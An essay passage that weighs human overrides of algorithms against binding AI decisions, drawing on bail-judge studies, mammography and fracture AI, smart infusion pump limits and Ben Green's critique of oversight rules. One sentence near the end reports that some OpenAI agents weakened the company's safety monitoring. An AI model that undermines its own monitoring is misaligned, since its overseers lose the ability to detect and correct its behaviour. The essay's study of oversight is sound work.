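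Employers do have that power. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 3% of the length an algorithm predicted, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. Families are suing UnitedHealth, which says the algorithm does not make coverage decisions. If the report is right, the company could truthfully say that a person made every decision, even though staff had almost no room to depart from the algorithm's prediction.

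A nurse at a Californian hospital described a similar problem to the *Wall Street Journal* that year. An alert indicated that her cancer patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but she was fairly sure it was wrong. She needed a doctor's approval to override it and expected to be disciplined if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood. British signallers must also approve overrides, but they know where the other trains are, whereas a doctor who has not seen the patient may know less than the nurse. Staff also learn to obey if their employer punishes them for wrongly overriding an alert but not for wrongly following it.

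### Bail judges and hiring managers

The largest test of overrides comes from an American city where software rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, journal version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied decisions that about 60 bail judges made there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations. They detained 12% of the people the software would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

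A judge may override the software because she predicts risk differently or because she wants to release more people. To separate these reasons, the researchers held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have got into trouble had the software released the 80% it rated least risky. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

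On average, the judges did worse than the software. The misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher, or 24 more people per 1,000. About 90% of judges did worse than the software when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random. These are percentages of judges, not of overrides. The other 10% of judges beat the software. They paid more attention to facts that the software ignored, such as drug use, mental health and money, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they became up to about 12 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants.

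A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge a risk score and recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
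| Judge disagreed with the software | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When shown the recommendations, the judge still rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for release, close to the pattern in the other city.

To count the judge's errors, the researchers again had to deal with outcomes that nobody sees. Call *p* the share of defendants who would offend if released, *F* the share whom the judge released and who did offend, and *D* the share given cash bail. The judge made errors by releasing the share *F* and by giving cash bail to defendants who would not have offended. Of all defendants, *p* − *F* were given cash bail and would have offended if released, so the share wrongly given cash bail is *D* − (*p* − *F*). The total error rate is therefore 2*F* + *D* − *p*. The researchers cannot measure *p*, but random assignment makes it the same in both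 groups, so it cancels when they compare the groups' error rates.

The recommendation did not improve the judge's decisions. The software alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

I think most of the conflict between the studies comes from what they compare. Angelova and colleagues let the software rank defendants but kept each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Software can rank people well and still set the threshold for release in the wrong place, and a rule that made its recommendations binding would impose both the ranking and the threshold. The Wisconsin trial also depends heavily on one judge, who may have been better than most.

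Judges' incentives also matter. In a natural experiment where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, the economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges who follow the software are blamed less for mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the software recommended it, then returned to normal shortly after the vote, with little change in misconduct. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

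The main study of hiring, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in 2018, covered 15 companies that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a computer-scored test. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. If managers had been spotting good people whom the test missed, the opposite should have happened.

### Doctors

Doctors often overrule software. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which they rejected between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Older studies summarised by Angelova and colleagues found that many doctors' departures from guidelines on irregular heartbeat were no better than random. But doctors were also less likely to follow medication guidelines for themselves and their families, perhaps because they knew better.

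The best recent numbers on overruling AI come from breast screening in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 260,739 examinations in which AI labelled some images "normal" and warned radiologists who had passed an image it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists sent 8,032 images on for discussion although the AI had called them normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 400 overrides. If the "normal" label had been binding, about 1,885 women would have avoided a needless recall and 20 would have had a cancer missed or found late.

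The warnings were more useful. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 1,156 they rejected are harder to judge, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

A Swedish trial of 54,991 women offers some evidence of how doctors treat an AI system's opinion. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the images, and if any of the three flagged an image, the radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

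| Who flagged the image | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the AI, although a flag from the AI led to twice as many cancers being found. The last column is better evidence that they were too sceptical of the AI than the 22%, which is not enough to prove it alone because anyone who recalls only the most alarming cases will have a high success rate. The last column also leaves out any cancers among the AI flags they rejected.

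Doctors who wrongly overrule AI may still be reasoning well. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of them, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. A radiologist who looks at the mark and sees healthy tissue has a good reason to dismiss it. Fifty-two of the 93 cancers were found only at the next screening round, so some may not have been visible earlier.

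Doctors did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested software on X-rays of children with a rare brittle-bone disease. When at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the software, they were right in 76 of 86 cases (88%). Five radiologists agreeing is a much stronger check than one doctor's judgment, and the children's bones were probably unlike most of those the software had learned from. But a hospital that made the software binding would have harmed these patients.

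Doctors also fail to overrule AI when they should. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that a second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits) but only 21% of those about benign masses.

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians deciding how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions restored part of it. But the clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed it, as if they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The crew at Ripley in 1957 made the same mistake when their whistle did not sound.

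Two studies show why the case for deferring to AI depends on the type of case. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine family doctors wrote treatment plans and then revised them after seeing AI advice. On specialist cases, their agreement with medical guidelines doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of cases from ordinary practice but only 7.5% of specialist ones, so they seem to have known roughly where they needed help. The sample was tiny, and the scoring rewarded thorough plans, which favours AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a randomised experiment with 228 physicians, those working without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions. The AI was good overall but weak on these complex cases. A rule that always favoured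 either the physician or the AI would not help much there.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules like Article 14 rest on an untested assumption. Some of the 41 policies he surveyed forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. He objected that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, because they accept bad advice, reject good advice and often can't tell the two apart. He also thought the policies do harm, because a government can introduce a flawed algorithm, point to the official who oversees it as the safeguard, and blame that official when the algorithm fails.

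Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before the public or its representatives approved its use.

The bail study supports his first objection for nine in ten judges. But people do sometimes catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a computer-generated score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

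Overseers also serve purposes other than accuracy. A defendant or patient can tell a person something that the software didn't collect, and can appeal to somebody with the power to change the result. This argument holds only if the overseer has time to listen, but according to Hindi (2025), Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

Green's evidence does not support requiring people to obey algorithms, though a legislator might read it that way. The flawed algorithms that worry him would do more damage if nobody could overrule them. A rule requiring deference would also have to pass his test.

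*Learning from Disagreement*, whose corresponding author works for a health company, argues that overrides are useful because each one gives the system an expert's judgement on a real patient to learn from. That is a good reason to log overrides, but not to assume they are right. Software trained on the bail judges' overrides would mostly have learned their mistakes. An override records what the judge or doctor preferred, so somebody still has to follow up the defendant or patient to find out whether it was correct.

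## Testing a rule that would require deference to AI

To judge whether to ban overrides, a hospital needs to know the share that were right, *p*, which it can find by following them up. A ban stops the wrong overrides, a share 1 − *p*, but it also forces people to carry out the machine's decision where they were right to reject it. If a wrong override does an average harm of *W* and a wrongly enforced machine decision does an average harm of *E*, the ban helps only when (1 − *p*) × *W* is greater than *p* × *E*.

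If 40 of 100 overrides are right, a ban on overriding prevents 60 human errors and enforces 40 machine errors. The ban therefore reduces total harm as long as a machine error does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a human error. In general, this break-even ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of overrides that are right.

Estimating *p* requires counting the cases where the person and the machine disagree, because *p* cannot be calculated from the machine's overall accuracy alone. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a doctor gets 80. If they disagree on 30 cases, the AI must be right in 20 and the doctor in 10, so the ratio is 2. If they disagree on only 12, the AI is right in 11 and the doctor in one, so the ratio is 11.

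Two invented hospital rules illustrate the test. Under Rule A, nobody may exceed an automatic dose limit without a second authorised person's approval. Under Rule B, clinicians must follow an AI system's diagnosis.

### Rule A: a ceiling on doses

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse programs. "Smart" pumps check the rate against a drug library, the hospital's own list of limits. At a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose. At a hard limit, the nurse has to change or cancel the dose. Rothschild and Keohane (2008), in *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety*, suggest that 20 units of insulin an hour should trigger a soft limit and 200 a hard one.

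Soft limits have roughly the same weakness as Britain's cancellable train warning. Nurses in an American newborn intensive care unit overrode 79% of alerts at the soft maximum, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019). Across 90 institutions, the override rate for soft limits was 92.9%, according to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026). *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005), an early trial in cardiac surgery units, used pumps without hard limits and compared periods with their checks on and off. There were 2.41 serious errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the checks on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could be due to chance.

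Five hospitals later added hard limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017), in *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, report that the average excess over the soft limit fell from 188% to 95%. The share of alerts that led to a change also rose, from 23.0% to 37.3%, but that would happen anyway once nurses could no longer exceed the hard limits. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, credit hard limits with 68% of "good catches". They count every hard-limit alert as a catch, so the figure is little evidence of how many were errors.

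Blocking therefore seems to work better than warning, and Rule A has about the right authority. Whether it is accurate enough depends on how high the hospital sets the ceiling.

At a Boston hospital, ordering software warned intensive-care prescribers about doses at least 5% above a standard maximum. They overrode 93% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate, according to *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018). When that many overrides are right, banning them is worthwhile only if a wrong override is about eight times as bad as a wrongly enforced limit. The harm data don't show whether it is. Wong and colleagues report 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 wrong overrides and 1.3 per 100 right ones, counting only drugs that patients received. The rate for wrong overrides is based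 on one event among 20 orders. The other 139 wrong orders never reached a patient, perhaps because a pharmacist or nurse caught them.

The result is very different for the newborn unit's hard limits. In three years and about 370,000 infusion starts, the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at 7 to 29 times the limit. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of them. Fifteen were real errors, and in the other five, nurses had probably entered a high rate to fill the tubing faster. If *p* is 25%, banning overrides reduces expected harm unless wrongly enforcing a limit does more than three times as much harm as wrongly overriding one. Filling the tubing slowly adds perhaps 45 minutes, which can matter in an emergency, but a newborn given many times the maximum dose of fentanyl could die.

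Rule A is also milder than a ban because the second person can approve correct overrides. Suppose that person approves 95% of the correct requests and 30% of the wrong ones. Per 100 requests at the Boston limits, the rule would stop about eight wrong doses and four correct ones, which is too little benefit for 100 interruptions. At the newborn unit's hard limits, it would stop more than 50 wrong doses and about one correct dose.

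Finding a useful second person is harder. Many hospitals already require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses do this in between about half of cases and nearly all, often because no colleague is free, and that there is little good evidence that it reduces errors. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a stricter arrangement, in which doctors who wanted to repeat a laboratory test had to phone the laboratory. They phoned after only 3% of alerts. Most of the repeats were probably unnecessary, but a tedious phone call also deters doctors with a good reason to repeat a test. For doses, a pharmacist who can see the patient's weight and kidney function would be a better authoriser than a second nurse reading the same label.

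The rule should also let a clinician proceed when nobody answers. Researchers in Philadelphia tested a nearly unbreakable block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of ordinary ones. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, though none was harmed. Letting a clinician proceed alone after a couple of minutes, with a review the next day, would avoid most such delays.

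When the equipment fails, the pump should not just stop, since a patient on vasopressors may depend on the drug from minute to minute. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests that an automatic system could fall back to a fixed rate within set limits and sound a loud alarm. Drug libraries also go out of date. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), a safety alert from the body that accredits American hospitals, advises setting aside pumps that have missed an update. A ceiling can check only the figures it has, so a pump cannot detect that a vial holds the wrong concentration. In 2006 three newborns in Indianapolis died after staff gave heparin from such vials.

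The rule's weakest point, as hospitals now run these pumps, is that a nurse can evade it by switching a pump to "basic mode", which bypasses the library. About 13% of infusion starts in the newborn unit, or roughly 48,000, ran that way with no dose limit. The pumps blocked one attempt in about 2,000 when the library was on, so if errors were equally common in basic mode, about 24 errors went through unchecked. Many of those nurses had an innocent reason, because the library did not list all the fluids they used. PSQH's *Smart Pump Workarounds* also lists emergencies, time pressure and alerts that staff do not believe as reasons. Rule A should therefore count basic mode as exceeding the ceiling, but the hospital should complete the library first.

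Rule A binds licensed staff at work, who already have a duty not to give tenfold overdoses. They should find a high dose ceiling easier to accept than American truckers found a 65 mph limiter. Rule A passes if the ceiling is high, staff can no longer use basic mode to get around it, and an emergency route exists.

### Rule B: an AI diagnosis that binds

No device can impose a diagnosis the way a limiter holds a lorry to 90 km/h. The hospital would have to discipline doctors who disagreed with the AI, or block treatment orders that did not match its diagnosis. Rule B is therefore a plain duty to obey, which lawmakers have rarely imposed even for much simpler machines.

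The best evidence for such a rule comes from trials that compared doctors using AI with AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two in which doctors working with a language model did not clearly outperform the model by itself. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if the pair does about as well as the AI alone, the doctors' right and wrong departures from its advice roughly cancel out, and banning them would gain little. Berz cites a Microsoft system that solved up to 85% of a set of published case studies, on which experienced doctors scored less than a quarter as high. A ban would probably improve results on cases like those, but journals publish cases because they are unusual.

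Doctors sometimes resist good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the AI's suggestion only 35% to 47% of the time. Rule B would have corrected the remaining diagnoses wherever the AI was right. But some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, and Rule B would make every doctor in that position do so. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, the AI advised starting a thyroid drug before tests had confirmed the need for it. One of the family doctors rejected that advice, but under Rule B the patient would have got the drug.

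The table applies the test to overrides that researchers have followed up. Banning overrides does more good than harm only if the harm from an enforced machine error is less than the harm from a wrong override multiplied by the figure in the last column.

| Overrides | Share that were right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doses just above the usual maximum, Boston | 89% | 0.13 |
| The same, for the antibiotic ceftazidime only | 44% | 1.25 |
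| Attempts to pass hard limits, newborn unit | 25% | 3 |
| Recalls after AI had called a mammogram normal, Germany | 1% | 94 |
| Five or more of seven radiologists contradicting fracture software | 88% | 0.13 |

Although the German row seems to clearly favor the machine, a binding "normal" label would do net harm if a missed or late cancer is worse than 94 needless recalls, and many women would say it is. The fracture software fails outright. Rule B fails on accuracy because it covers every diagnosis, including cases like these.

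A narrower version might pass. A hospital could require a second radiologist to agree before anyone dismisses an AI's cancer warning. Enforcing a machine error would then usually lead to a needless test rather than a missed cancer, and the rule would have the same form as Rule A.

Rule B also has an unusual evasion problem, because a doctor can influence the AI's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult cases, with and without a doctor's opinion, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than without an opinion. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. A doctor who wanted a particular diagnosis could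 mention it while describing the patient and then obey the result, though most doctors who did this would not mean to cheat.

The hospital could require the AI to answer before the doctor enters an opinion, but that would also lose the benefit of an expert's opinion, which raised the same measure by 20.4 points, although part of that gain was the model repeating the expert's list. Doctors could also ask again until they got an answer they liked. Running each case many times and keeping only what appears in most answers would make this harder. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, the models repeated 32.1% of potentially fatal suggestions without that filter and 5.3% with it.

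An AI system's breakdowns are harder to notice than a pump's. A pump that loses power sounds an alarm, but an AI system can give a fluent answer about a patient quite unlike those it was trained on. If the hospital notices and switches the system off, its doctors go back to diagnosing alone after months or years of following instructions, much as the driver at Southall drove without the horn he was used to.

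Rule B constrains patients as well as doctors, because a patient who asks for a second opinion may get the same model's answer from another doctor. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard their output.

### Where the comparison with older safeguards breaks down

Speed limiters, interlocks and train protection each compare a measured quantity with a limit, and an inspector can check the measurement with another instrument. Rule A works partly because a dose is also a number that can be compared with a limit. A diagnosis draws on symptoms, images and a patient's history, and no instrument can supply a reading to check it against.

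There is often no agreed right answer when the doctor has to decide. A railway can tell within seconds whether a train has passed a red signal, but a hospital may wait years to find out whether a diagnosis was right. By the time it learns *p*, it may be using a different system. If follow-up takes two years and the manufacturer updates the AI twice a year, its estimate of *p* will be for a version four updates old.

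Updates matter because they change a system's behaviour, sometimes without changing its name. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time with extended reasoning off and up to 82.5% with it on. A hospital might choose between those settings by price. The newborn unit also changed its drug library four or five times a year, but a pharmacist could read every number that changed.

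Copies of one AI system also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 500 hospitals each see four patients a year with a disease that the system always misses. Under Rule B, all 2,000 patients go undiagnosed each year, and no hospital sees enough of them to notice a pattern. If doctors could overrule the system and one in three recognised the disease, about 670 patients would get the right diagnosis, and their records would show what the AI was missing. Older machines can share a fault too, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed, but crashes are much easier to notice than missed diagnoses.

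Rule B would also have to move liability from the doctor to the hospital or the manufacturer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Following the tool may mean unnecessary treatment. Overruling it means writing a justification and taking the malpractice risk that Froomkin and colleagues warned about. Rule B would remove that choice but might leave the doctor liable, so courts could punish a doctor for an error that the hospital had ordered. Berz argues that courts may already draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information about the AI under its control, which would at least stop the hospital or the manufacturer from benefiting from the system's opacity.

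OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had themselves weakened the company's safety monitoring, which a speed limiter cannot do.

### The answer from each side

Supporters of Rule B can reply that most of these objections apply to doctors too. Nobody can check a doctor's judgement with an instrument, its errors take just as long to appear, and it varies with tiredness and the time of day. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares AI's invented facts with well-known human failures, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, and argues that both need a single standard. Overrides can also be biased. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that judges in Kentucky were more likely to overrule a low risk score when the defendant was Black. An error shared by every copy of an AI also needs correcting only once, whereas a hospital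 has to retrain its doctors one at a time.

The strongest answer to this is that somebody has to find the shared error first. Once doctors may not disagree with the AI, the hospital has no overrides to follow up and cannot tell whether Rule B still passes the test after the next update. It could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and still require them to follow the AI. That would keep *p* measurable, but it would take up time the rule might otherwise have saved. A hospital that collected these independent diagnoses would have little reason to ignore them. It could instead send each disagreement to a second doctor, which would be closer to Rule A than to Rule B.
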